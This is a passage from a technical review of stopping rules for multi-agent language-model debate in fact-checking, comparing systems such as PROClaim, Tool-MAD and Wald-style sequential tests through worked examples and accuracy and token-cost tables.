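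*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) ties the search more closely to the argument. Its system, PROClaim, checks claims about COVID-19 against abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The proposer, called the plaintiff, runs on GPT-5-mini, and the skeptic, called the defence, runs on DeepSeek-V3.2. Before the debate, one model splits the claim into premises and another scores each document for relevance and credibility. The system multiplies the two scores and admits a document if the result is above 0.5. A highly relevant study (0.9) of middling credibility (0.5) would score 0.45, and the system would mark it as disputed.

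In each round, both sides identify a gap in the evidence and propose a search. A presiding model refines the query, and the system adds only passages that differ enough from those it already has. Either side can also request an expert witness, played by another model. When the debate ends, the two sides swap roles and argue the case again. Three judges, each running on a different model, then read both debates and vote.

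One claim was that heart muscle damage is *not* associated with COVID-19 in hospital patients. The plaintiff had to defend it and argued that raised heart-damage markers are common in any severe illness. The defence cited autopsies showing dead heart muscle cells. The plaintiff then called a cardiologist as an expert witness, who testified against the plaintiff's case. Two of the three judges correctly rejected the claim. By then the system had collected 124 documents and used 441,109 tokens on this claim.

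PROClaim allows up to ten rounds per debate and has four ways to stop earlier. Chowdhury and colleagues counted how often each one ended a debate, over 360 debates:

| Reason for stopping | Share of debates |
|---|---|
| The debaters' scores for their own arguments levelled off | 49.7% |
| The presiding model was ready to hear the verdict | 40.8% |
| A separate critic found the debate resolved | 6.4% |
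| Searches stopped finding anything new | 3.1% |

### Did the debate help, or the documents?

Tool-MAD averaged 71.0 percent over four datasets with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 44.0 percent for a single agent that could search the Wikipedia index. That baseline looks badly set up, because the same model scored 47.0 percent with no search at all. It is more useful to compare debates that differ only in the debaters' tools. The figures below are averages over the same four datasets, with 200 claims from each.

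| Debaters' tools | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search for either | 51.8% |
| Web search for one | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia index for one | 61.1% |
| Web search for both | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia index for both | 63.3% |
| One with each | 71.0% |

Debaters given different sources scored almost 8 points higher than debaters given the same one. This fits Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's condition that exchange can add something when debaters hold different evidence. But the experiment did not test a single model that reads both sets of documents, so it does not establish whether debate adds anything beyond access to the second source.

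The other ablations have a similar problem. Accuracy on FEVER rose through the third round and fell slightly in the fourth, but each round also introduced new documents. Rewriting the queries added at most 2.5 points on any dataset, or five claims out of 200.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared debate with single model calls that also used retrieved documents, and the best single call beat both kinds of debate they tested. On 120 claims, one call to GPT-5-mini got 103 right (85.8 percent) and one call to DeepSeek-V3.2 got 96. PROClaim, a courtroom-style debate in which the same two models argued the case, got 98 (81.7 percent) and used about 211,000 tokens per claim. A standard debate with retrieval got 86 (71.7 percent). PROClaim had more documents than the single calls (an average of 67.5 versus 19), so a shortage of evidence didn't hold it back. Weaker judges might have, since GPT-5-mini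 argued the case but didn't judge it.

Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single call leaves no record of how the arguments held up, and such a record may well be of some value to a human fact-checker. They also note that the best of three PROClaim runs would score 95.8 percent, but that figure is of no use to a fact-checker because picking the best run for each claim requires knowing the answer.

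In PROClaim's ablations, accuracy fell by 7.5 points without new retrieval during the debate, by 4.2 without the role swap and by 3.3 with one judge instead of three. These figures are rough, because three complete runs scored 95.0, 81.7 and 79.0 percent, a spread wider than any of the drops. The version without new retrieval was also limited to three rounds instead of ten, so its drop can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

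A cleaner comparison would give the debate system and every baseline the same documents. *Beyond Detection* (2025) comes close by rerunning each of its non-debate baselines with a similar search step. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) argues that baselines should also get the same budget as the debate system.

### Letting the evidence decide when to stop

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProClaim, which has almost the same name as PROClaim but no debate between a proposer and a skeptic. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searches for papers, and a smaller model extracts facts from them and marks each as supporting, refuting or neutral. The facts go into a file outside the agent's prompt. A judge then scores, from 0 to 1, whether the file contains enough evidence.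 If the score is 0.8 or higher, the agent stops and gives its verdict. Otherwise, it searches for the missing evidence, with a cap of four iterations.

The judge here only decides when to stop and never rules on the claim, so researchers can swap judges to measure the effect of the stopping decision. Ai and colleagues compared two general language models with a small neural network trained to score evidence, using each as the judge on 101 claims from SIGNOR, a database of protein interactions. A typical claim is "CSK directly activates SRC", which is false according to the database. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the label, and an abstention counts as a miss.

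| Judge | Agreement | Average judge calls before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.80 | 3.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.71 | 2.63 |

The general models stopped earlier because they gave higher scores. Haiku's scores were mostly close to 1, so it rarely judged the evidence insufficient. The trained judge led Haiku by only about four claims, but it also led on a sample of 120 claims from three databases (0.83 compared with 0.74), and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.80 as judge on that sample, too close to the trained judge's result to show which is better.

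A wider test used 40 claims from each of five databases in biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. Its results average 0.77 with the trained judge, 0.76 with Sonnet as judge, 0.73 with Haiku and 0.68 with Qwen. Telling the agent to use all four iterations gave 0.65. Ai and colleagues emphasise the trained judge's lead over this fixed setting, but a judge that returned random scores reached 0.70. Having a judge read the evidence does seem to help, though by less than the comparison with fixed iterations suggests, and a weak judge may be no better than chance at deciding when to stop.

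The trained judge also has a narrow definition of "sufficient" evidence. In its training data, a set of papers counted as insufficient if it was irrelevant to the claim or split evenly for and against it. Four papers in favor and one against, for example, counted as sufficient. The judge therefore mostly learned to recognise papers that are on topic and agree with each other. That is a reasonable stand-in for scientific consensus, but the judge would also accept a few papers that repeat the same mistake.

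Other systems specify what the evidence must contain. *HALT* (2026) lists the facts a question requires, checks each new passage against the list, and stops searching once every fact has a match. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) also identifies which facts together establish an answer, because a model asked for its overall impression can overlook a missing fact, such as one of two dates. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) instead estimates the risk of stopping now and compares it with the value of one more step.

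### Agreement is not sufficiency

A stopping rule based on agreement depends on the debaters' answers, while one based on sufficiency depends on the documents found. For example, suppose the debaters are checking the FEVER claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county, and the search has found only the page placing the riots in Los Angeles County. Both debaters may answer "supported" because they remember from training that this county is the most populous. An agreement rule would stop there, but HALT would continue the search because the population ranking on its list would still be unmatched.

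Tool-MAD's faithfulness check is meant to prevent agreement without evidence, but it could miss this case. The check scores the share of an answer's statements that the documents support. If an answer makes four statements and only the one about population lacks support, it scores 0.75 and passes, even though the verdict depends on that statement.

In a debate with fixed roles, the evidence may also settle the claim in the first round while the skeptic keeps objecting, as instructed. Waiting for agreement would then waste every remaining round. DebateCV avoids this by stopping when there is a clear verdict or when the debaters start repeating themselves. Repetition shows that they have run out of things to say about the documents they have, though another search might give them more.

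PROClaim's ablation suggests that judges can agree more when they have less evidence, because they have less to disagree about. Without new retrieval, the system had 37.5 documents per claim instead of 67.5. Agreement among the three judges, corrected for chance, rose from 0.468 to 0.599, while accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent.

*Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) combines the two approaches. The two sides argue from separate sets of articles, and after each round the judge decides whether there is enough information for a verdict. This still relies on a general model to judge what is enough, which was the weak point in the ProClaim experiment.

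A sufficiency rule also needs a default verdict for claims on which the evidence never becomes sufficient. PROClaim and ProClaim have opposite defaults. PROClaim counts an inconclusive verdict as "supported" because the skeptic has failed to prove its case. ProClaim's definition of "refuted" includes claims for which a thorough search finds no support. A claim that nobody has studied could therefore be "supported" in one system and "refuted" in the other. The better verdict would be "not enough evidence", but systems are still poor at giving it correctly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in AVeriTeC's second public competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

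## Which signals show that a debate has converged?

A debate can settle in two ways. The debaters may come to agree, or they may go on disagreeing while their answers and arguments stop changing. *SMADE-IE* (2026), a debate system for extracting information from text, tests for both. It stops when one answer is clearly ahead, or when the probabilities of the answers barely move from one round to the next. Most systems rely on a single test, usually one of these six:

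| Signal | The debate stops when | Earliest stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | every debater gives the same answer | round 1 |
| Majority | more than half give the same answer | round 1 |
| Entropy | the spread of answers falls below a threshold | round 1 |
| Repeated verdict | the judge's leading answer is the same two rounds running | round 2 |
| Embedding distance | two successive revisions barely change the meaning of a draft | round 3 |
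| Score plateau | the gap between the judge's scores stops moving | round 2 |

The last three rules compare rounds, so they can't stop a debate until at least two rounds are complete. On an easy claim, this means at least one more round than an agreement rule would need.

### Agreement among the debaters

Unanimity is the simplest rule, and 20.6 percent of the set-ups that Motger and colleagues catalogued use it to settle the answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares it with two looser thresholds, a majority (50 percent of the debaters) and a supermajority (66 percent). In small panels, these two thresholds can require the same number of votes. Two debaters out of three make 66.7 percent, which passes both. With five debaters, a majority takes three votes and a supermajority takes four.

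Any agreement rule needs a fallback for debates that never reach the threshold. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, requires unanimity at first and accepts a supermajority at the turn limit. A panel of five stuck at 4–1 would debate to the limit and then return the answer it already had. A panel stuck at 3–2 would miss even the lower threshold. The voting protocols in *Voting or Consensus?* use the first debater's solution if there is no decision by the round cap, which is simple but arbitrarily lets one debater decide the result.

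In practice, panels reach unanimity quickly. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), a rule that stopped debates at unanimity ended them after an average of 1.36 to 1.81 rounds, depending on the subject. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), where models checked computer code, the first round of debate removed most of the disagreement, and the second and third rounds accounted for only 7 percent of the drop. Stopping at unanimity therefore takes little compute, but a panel may agree on a wrong answer.

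### Stance entropy

A majority rule ignores how the minority votes, and a unanimity rule lets one debater hold up the rest. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, propose a rule in between, based on entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of answers is. If p is the share of debaters who choose a given answer, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log2 p

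where the sum runs over all the answers. It is 0 when everyone agrees and grows as the answers scatter. The debate stops when H is below the threshold

θ = Hmax(1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of debaters, Hmax is the entropy when every possible answer has an equal share, and k is a constant that Bilgin and colleagues set to 0.14. The part in brackets is 0.34 for three debaters, 0.50 for five and 0.62 for seven, so larger panels can stop with more disagreement. That makes sense, because a large panel is less likely to become unanimous.

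Take a question with four options, for which Hmax is log2 4, or 2. If three debaters split 2–1, the entropy is (2/3 × 0.585) + (1/3 × 1.585) = 0.92. The threshold is 2 × 0.34 = 0.69, so the debate continues. If seven debaters split 3–2–2, the entropy is 1.56 and the threshold 1.25, and again the debate continues. Working through other splits, and repeating the exercise for questions with ten options, gives some odder results:

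| Debaters | Split | Entropy | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2–1 | 0.92 | continue (0.69) | stop (1.14) |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.97 | stop (1.01) | stop (1.67) |
| 5 | 3–1–1 | 1.37 | continue (1.01) | stop (1.67) |
| 7 | 4–3 | 0.99 | stop (1.25) | stop (2.08) |
| 7 | 4–2–1 | 1.38 | continue (1.25) | stop (2.08) |
| 7 | 3–2–2 | 1.56 | continue (1.25) | stop (2.08) |
| 7 | 2–2–2–1 | 1.95 | continue (1.25) | stop (2.08) |

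The numbers in brackets are the thresholds. With four options, a panel split 4–3 stops while a panel split 4–2–1 continues, although the leading answer has four votes in both and a bigger lead in the second. This happens because entropy measures how scattered the votes are, not how far ahead the leader is. With ten options, a three-way tie among seven debaters counts as convergence. This looks like a flaw in the threshold, which grows with the number of possible answers even if nobody chooses most of them.

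Bilgin and colleagues tested values of k on 100 four-option questions and chose the one with the best average accuracy. They then varied k from 0.10 to 0.18 on ten-option questions, and accuracy changed little. This is probably in part because a small panel can split in only a few ways, so most changes to k don't alter any decision. But with five debaters and four options, lowering k from 0.14 to 0.13 reduces the threshold to 0.96, and a 3–2 split then goes to another round.

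For a yes-or-no claim, Hmax is 1. A 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72, which is above the threshold of 0.50, so panels of three and five must be unanimous to stop. A panel of seven can stop with one dissenter.

### What the rules cost and how well they do

To compare the rules, Bilgin and colleagues ran debates of up to five rounds on four sets of 100 questions, and applied the voting rules to the same debates. They repeated each experiment five times. The debaters were three small open models and GPT-5-mini, in panels of three, five and seven. They spoke in sequence, so even in the first round the later speakers had read the earlier ones.

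The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens generated per question for panels of seven. The exam questions are from MMLU-Pro and have ten options each. The contract questions are from CUAD and are about whether a contract contains a particular kind of clause.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B, exam | GPT-5-mini, exam | GPT-5-mini, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 40.4% (458) | 82.8% (979) | 83.4% (670) |
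| Majority | 46.4% (2,602) | 82.6% (4,656) | 80.2% (3,881) |
| Unanimity | 46.6% (4,119) | 82.8% (4,989) | 80.2% (4,183) |
| Stance entropy | 47.0% (1,860) | 82.6% (4,656) | 80.2% (4,034) |
| Judge's repeated verdict | 46.8% (5,418) | 83.0% (4,849) | 80.4% (4,218) |
| No early stop | 46.4% (7,295) | 82.8% (18,425) | 81.8% (16,885) |

In the last row the debate always runs for five rounds, and the answer with the highest average stated confidence wins.

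The stopping rule made almost no difference to accuracy on the exam questions. The Llama panels scored between 46.4 and 47.0 percent under every rule, while their accuracy typically varied by two or three points between runs. But stopping on stance entropy used less than half as many tokens as waiting for unanimity and about a quarter as many as running all five rounds. It also used fewer tokens than a majority rule, partly because, with ten options, it can stop before any answer has a majority. Stopping this early did no measurable harm to accuracy, which suggests that the later rounds added little. It is weaker evidence that entropy is a good measure of convergence.

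The rule also leaves unreadable answers out of the calculation, so if only one of three debaters gives a valid answer, the entropy is 0 and the debate stops. This could explain some of its savings with weak models. With GPT-5-mini on the exam questions, stance entropy and the majority rule had exactly the same accuracy and token count in panels of three and seven.

On these questions, GPT-5-mini panels were right about as often as a single GPT-5-mini call, but they used nearly five times as many tokens, even with the rule that used the fewest. The Llama panels beat a single Llama call by about six points, but Bilgin and colleagues didn't compare them with a vote over independent calls, which might have done as well.

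On the contract questions, a single call scored higher than debate under every stopping rule. GPT-5-mini scored 83.4 percent alone and at most 80.6 percent in a panel of three. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.8 percent alone and at most 71.0 percent in a panel of three. Bilgin and colleagues don't establish why. They limited debaters to five sentences per turn, which may have cut short the reasoning that a legal question needs, although turns were also shorter on general-knowledge questions, where debate did no worse.

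### The judge's answer repeats

The judge in the experiment, GPT-5-mini, scores each debater's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, for a maximum of 40. The criteria include the quality of the evidence and the handling of counterarguments. The program averages the scores of the debaters who back each answer, and the answer with the highest average leads.

Suppose two debaters answer A and score 30 and 26, while a third answers C and scores 31. C leads because A's average score is only 28, even though A has more votes. If C also leads after the second round, the debate stops and returns C. If the leader changes or the scores tie, the program uses the majority rule instead. The judge isn't needed if the debaters are unanimous after round one.

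This rule helped most with weak debaters. On MMLU, an easier four-option exam, panels of three running on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 67.2 percent with the judge and 60.4 percent under the majority rule. But GPT-5-mini scored 90.8 percent on the same questions in a single call, so anyone who can afford it as a judge would get much better results by asking it the questions directly.

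*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator to decide after each round whether the debate should continue or stop, and to give the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on questions that need several steps of reasoning, the system did best when the moderator did both jobs, scoring 72.0 percent. Using the moderator only to stop the debate, with a majority vote for the answer, gave 66.2 percent. Using it only to answer, after a fixed three rounds, gave 62.0 percent.

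### The text stops changing in meaning

Voting rules need short answers that a program can compare. When models revise a paragraph, the wording of their drafts will differ even if the meaning is the same. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) instead compares the drafts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that retrieval systems also use to match claims with documents.

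The loop has a writer, which drafts an answer from a few retrieved passages, and a critic, which comments on it. The writer then revises. This is close to the exchange between proposer and skeptic, though the writer is trying to improve a text and has no claim to defend. After each revision, the program calculates the distance between the new draft and the previous one:

d = 1 − cos(new draft, previous draft)

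The distance d is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and larger if the meaning has shifted. The loop stops once d has been below 0.06 for two revisions in a row. The second revision, called the "patience window", guards against stopping because one change happened to be small by chance.

One test question was "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", to which the reference answer is no.

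| Draft | Words | Distance from previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The third and fourth drafts are both below the threshold, so the loop stops at four drafts instead of the maximum of six.

Distance is one of four tests in the full system. The program first checks whether the critic has approved the draft, then whether the distances are small enough, then whether the quality score has failed to rise since the last draft. The last test is the round cap, which ends the debate even if no other test is met. A language model assigns the quality score, from 0 to 1. The system includes this score because a draft can stop changing while it is still bad.

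Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, but this follows from the cap and would hold for any signal. An earlier version of the project made the much stronger claim that the drafts must approach a single fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew that claim for lack of support and now only conjectures that distances shrink on average. The data fit this conjecture, since over 300 revisions the distances tended to fall and 80 percent were below 0.06. But the distances fell at every step in only about 5 percent of the sequences, which is why the patience window is useful.

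Shrivastava then replayed different stopping rules over the same drafts for 60 questions. The changes in the table are relative to always running six rounds.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four tests | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
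| Best draft, chosen with hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38 percent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. A fixed cap of three rounds saved more, also with no detectable loss, and the first draft scored best of all the practical options. On these questions, a smaller cap would have worked better than the distance rule. Shrivastava notes that the questions may be a poor test because the answers are short and a single draft often suffices. All the models were also small, including the one that scored quality.

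Adding the quality check more than doubled the cost because the program had to call the judge after every draft. The judge also read the correct answer when it scored each draft, which no system in actual use could do. Even with that help, the check didn't improve the final score.

The last row shows that the sequence usually contained a much better draft, but neither the distance nor the change in quality identified it. Stopping when the text settles saves money but doesn't select the best version.

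Embedding distance may also be small when the verdict has reversed, because adding or removing the word "not" can reverse a verdict while leaving most of the text unchanged. A fact-checking system should probably also require that the verdict has stayed the same before treating the debate as converged.

### The judge's scores stop moving

In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024), two advocates defend rival answers to a question, and a judge scores both sides after each round on six criteria worth up to 20 points each. If the judge gives 95 and 87 in one round and 97 and 90 in the next, the gap between the scores shrinks from 8 to 7. The debate stops when this gap stays nearly the same from one round to the next, or when the token budget runs out. A jury of models then reads the transcript and votes.

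The tests ran mainly on GPT-4-Turbo, and the task was to pick the answer that people preferred. Across 1,200 debates, 58 percent ended by round two, and the average was 2.71 rounds out of a maximum of five. The rule cut token use by 40 percent compared with always running five rounds. When Harrasse and colleagues forced debates to continue past the stopping point, only 6 percent of the verdicts changed, mostly where the debate had been close to a tie. Forcing debates to continue is a good way to test a stopping rule because it directly measures what the skipped rounds would have changed.

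Harrasse and colleagues also offer a proof that the gap converges to the true difference between the answers, but the proof assumes that the average gap converges to that difference. A judge with a steady bias would produce a steady gap too. They also instruct the judge, in one of the prompts, to give feedback that will drive the scores further apart, so the gap partly reflects the judge's feedback.

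PROClaim, the courtroom-style system for checking COVID-19 claims, later used a similar plateau rule that ended about half of its debates, though its debaters scored their own arguments.

A plateau rule has an advantage over entropy when there are only two debaters. If each debater names one answer, entropy is 0 when they agree and 1 when they disagree, so it adds nothing to a plain check for agreement. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, Chang and Chang (2025) get a finer signal by having both debaters state probabilities and measuring disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the debaters give probability to entirely different answers. If one debater gives a claim a 90 percent chance of being true and the other gives it 10 percent, the divergence is 0.53. If the second debater moves to 40 percent, it falls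 to 0.21, which shows that the two are moving closer even though they would still name opposite verdicts.

One debate system stops when the debaters' disagreement and the uncertainty in their combined forecast have both levelled off for several rounds, and the cited evidence passes a quality threshold. In one medical case, the debaters began with different lists of possible illnesses and a divergence of 0.56. The divergence fell to 0.37 and then 0.02, and by the third round both debaters gave dengue fever, the correct diagnosis, a probability of 60 percent.

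On 1,500 such cases with models from 2024, debates averaged 2.7 rounds and 18,400 tokens, compared with 3.3 rounds and 22,600 tokens for a debate in the style of Liang and colleagues. Accuracy was 77.8 percent, compared with 74.1 percent. These gains can't all be attributed to the stopping rule, because the system also filters evidence and adjusts how aggressively the debaters argue. That adjustment also makes falling disagreement a less reliable sign of convergence. The system prompts the debaters to challenge each other in the early rounds and to build on points of agreement later, so some of the fall in disagreement results from the prompts.

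The threshold for counting a change in scores as "no change" should depend on how much the scores vary by chance. A fixed threshold can't account for that variation, so some systems use statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead.

### When the skeptic never agrees

Most of these rules come from panels, whose members can change their answers. A skeptic with a fixed role can't agree, so a program that waits for it to do so will always run to the round limit. *Tool-MAD* can stop on consensus only because neither of its debaters has to defend an assigned side.

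Asking the skeptic to say when it is satisfied may not work either. One rule Shrivastava tested was to stop once the critic approved the draft, but every question still ran all six rounds. Making the skeptic easier to satisfy would defeat its purpose. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions auditable, insists that a critic should succeed by finding faults, not by reaching agreement.

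The signal of convergence therefore has to come from somewhere other than the skeptic's verdict, and the judge is the obvious source. In Liang and colleagues' loop, the judge decides after each round whether there is a solution. A stricter rule would require the judge to reach the same verdict twice, which would take a second round.

Another signal is how much each round changes. In *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026), an advocate, a skeptic and an arbitrator check research hypotheses against published papers. The system keeps a list of smaller claims and marks each as supported, contested, refuted or unknown, with a level of confidence. The debate stops after a round in which fewer than 10% of the claims change status or confidence. One change in a list of ten is exactly 10%, so the debate continues, while one change in a list of twelve is about 8%, so it stops.

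This doesn't require agreement, since the list can settle even if a claim stays contested forever. In practice, the list settled too easily. In 36 of 40 runs, nothing on it changed in the first round, so the system stopped there. In 77.5 percent of runs, the system stopped with more than 30 percent of the claims unresolved.

The experiment's design partly explains why many claims stayed unresolved. The system is supposed to ask a researcher for missing information between rounds, but in the experiment the reply was always that there was no additional context. Running three rounds regardless didn't help, since 85 percent of those runs also ended with many claims unresolved, after more than twice as many model calls. Stopping early was therefore reasonable, but it didn't mean the hypothesis had been settled. The stopping rule can also miss real changes because it matches entries by their exact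 wording. If the system rephrases a claim and changes its status at the same time, the rule doesn't count the change.

The third possibility is to stop when the skeptic has no serious objections left. *CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to answer questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank. The skeptic looks for six kinds of fault, including wrong numbers, confused fiscal years and overstated causes, and rates the severity of each as low, medium or high. The proposer gets another turn only if at least one fault is rated high and there have been fewer than two rebuttals. The skeptic can therefore keep reporting less severe faults without prolonging the debate.

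Removing the debate lowered the system's faithfulness score, which measures how well the evidence supports its answers, from 0.889 to 0.770. But Faria and colleagues compared this adaptive debate only with no debate, not with a fixed two rounds for every disputed claim. The result therefore supports using debate but provides little evidence about the stopping rule.

The rule also depends on the skeptic to rate its own objections, and a model whose job is to find fault may well rate them too highly. In Giovannelli and Kent's debates, the judge rules on each objection separately, so a program could instead count the objections the judge upheld in the latest round and stop when there are none. Objections that the judge leaves unresolved would need a separate rule, since repeating them won't settle them but new evidence might.

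## How do statistical tests decide when to stop?

Statistical tests are meant to separate real changes in a debate from chance ones, but a stopping rule has to run after every round and could be wrong each time. If a test wrongly signals convergence 5 percent of the time, it would do so at least once in 23 percent of debates with five independent rounds. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that methods designed for a fixed amount of data lose their guarantees when the data determine when to stop.

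Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, measure how often a panel's members are right and stop the debate when that distribution stabilizes. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a test Abraham Wald designed in the 1940s for data that arrive one piece at a time.

### Counting the judges who are right

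Hu and colleagues use a panel of seven copies of one model. They call these copies judges because most of the tasks involve judging something, such as which of two answers to a question is better. The panel debates for up to ten rounds. After each round, the researchers count how many of the seven judges are right on each question, so a set of 620 questions gives 620 counts, each between 0 and 7.

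If every judge were right with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct judges out of seven would follow a binomial distribution. With p at 0.5, all seven would be right on only 0.8 percent of questions. Real panels are unanimous far more often, because some questions are easy for every copy and others mislead every copy.

The Beta-Binomial distribution allows for this by letting p vary from question to question. Two parameters, α and β, control which values of p are common. The probability that s judges out of k are right is

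C(k, s) × B(s + α, k − s + β) / B(α, β)

where C(k, s) is the number of ways to pick s judges out of k, and B is the Beta function, a standard function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α and β are both 1, every value of p is equally likely, and each count from 0 to 7 has a probability of 1/8. If both are 0.5, values near 0 and 1 are more common, and the probability that all seven judges are right rises to 21 percent.

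Hu and colleagues mix two of these distributions, with weights w and 1 − w, to capture different kinds of behaviour, such as attentive and inattentive judging. That makes five parameters to estimate in each round. They use a standard method called expectation–maximization, which alternates between two steps:

1. For each question, calculate how likely it is that its count came from each distribution. If the weights are equal and a count of 6 has a probability of 0.20 under one distribution and 0.05 under the other, the first gets 80 percent of the credit.
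2. Refit both distributions, with each question weighted by that credit, and update w.

The program repeats these steps until the fit barely improves. It then draws a cumulative curve, which gives, for every value x between 0 and 1, the share of questions on which the judges' probability of being right is at most x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between this round's curve and the last one's:

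D = max |F(x) this round − F(x) last round|

Suppose the judges have at most a 50 percent chance of being right on 40 percent of questions in round 3 and on 36 percent in round 4. The gap at x = 0.5 is then 0.04, and if no other point has a larger gap, D is 0.04. The debate stops once D has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

Hu and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to decide when to stop, but they don't run the test itself. In the usual two-sample test, the threshold depends on the amount of data, and for two independent samples of 620 questions it would be about 0.08. Hu and colleagues use 0.05 regardless of the number of questions, and their samples aren't independent because every round uses the same questions. Their 0.05 is therefore a limit on the distance between distributions, not a 5 percent error rate.

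The curve can also settle while the judges are often wrong. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs for judges to compare, the number of correct judges per question had moved towards either seven or zero by round 2. If all seven judges were wrong on the same third of the questions in every round, D would be zero.

### How much computation it saves

Hu and colleagues tested the rule on 22 combinations of model and question set. It stopped the debate after 2 to 8 rounds, and 5.1 on average, out of a maximum of ten. Accuracy was lower than after all ten rounds in 18 of the 22 combinations, by at most 1.03 percentage points, and never higher, so the skipped rounds would probably have helped slightly.

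Ten rounds is a generous maximum, though. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, the paper also gives results for a fixed three rounds:

| Question set | Rounds before stopping | Accuracy at three rounds | Accuracy when stopped | Accuracy at ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | 4 | 81.4% | 81.7% | 82.3% |
| JudgeBench | 6 | 67.6% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
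| TruthfulQA | 5 | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| MLLM-Judge | 5 | 68.2% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| JudgeAnything | 8 | 85.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

In this comparison, the adaptive rule used an average of 5.5 rounds instead of three and gained about 0.3 points. The paper incorrectly describes the rule as using fewer rounds on average.

The threshold also affects how many rounds the debate runs. With Gemini on JudgeBench, a threshold of 0.01 never stopped the debate early, 0.05 stopped it after six rounds and 0.20 after four. On JudgeAnything, which has only 180 questions, the gap fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose again and did not settle until round 6. Requiring two consecutive rounds below the threshold prevents the debate from stopping on such a dip, as Shrivastava's patience window does.

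### Why it can't check one new claim

The rule also has a more basic limitation, which is that it needs the correct answers in advance and stops every debate in the batch at the same time. In its pseudocode, the input for each round is the number of correct judges for each question, and the output is a single final round for the whole set.

Someone checking a new claim doesn't know the correct answer, so the program can't count how many judges are right. Even with the answer, a single claim would give only one count per round, which isn't enough to estimate five parameters. A developer could instead count how many judges support the panel's leading answer. That doesn't require the correct answer, but the stopping rule would then track agreement instead of accuracy, and it would still need a batch of claims.

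The rule is better suited to choosing a round cap in advance. A fact-checking team could run the panel on a few hundred claims that people have already checked, find that it settles after five rounds, and use five rounds for new claims. This is a sensible way to choose a cap, but it gives easy and hard claims the same one. Hu and colleagues' debate procedure has only a unanimity rule for stopping on individual questions.

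### Wald's test on a consensus score

Morandi's rule does work on a single debate. After each round, a judge model reads the debaters' latest positions and gives a consensus score between 0 and 1 for how closely they agree. The judge doesn't decide who is right. The program uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses, that the debate has converged and that it hasn't.

To do this, it needs to know which scores are typical under each hypothesis. Let f1(s) be the probability density of a score s in converged debates, and f0(s) the density in debates that haven't converged. A score then counts as evidence according to

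ln [f1(s) / f0(s)]

which is positive if the score is more typical of converged debates and negative if it is more typical of the others. The program adds up this value over the rounds. It stops and declares convergence if the total reaches an upper boundary, and stops and declares the debate unresolved if the total falls to a lower one. Otherwise, the debate goes on to another round, up to a cap of eight.

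The boundaries depend on the error rates the user will accept. If α is the acceptable probability of declaring convergence when there is none, and β is the acceptable probability of missing convergence when it exists, the upper boundary is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower boundary is ln(β/(1 − α)). (These are not the α and β of the Beta distribution.) With both at 5 percent, the boundaries are ±ln 19, or about ±2.94.

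Setting the threshold at ln 19 limits the chance of declaring convergence in an unconverged debate to 1/19, or about 5 percent. When the total reaches ln 19, the scores so far are at least 19 times as probable in a converged debate as in an unconverged one. This holds for every sequence of scores that ends with a declaration of convergence. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1 in converged debates, so they add up to at most 1/19 in unconverged ones. The argument works for sequences of any length, so checking after every round doesn't raise the limit.

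### A worked example

Morandi illustrates the test with two Beta distributions. Scores in unconverged debates follow Beta(3.5, 6), with an average of 0.37, and scores in converged debates follow Beta(6, 3), with an average of 0.67. The evidence from a score s then simplifies to about

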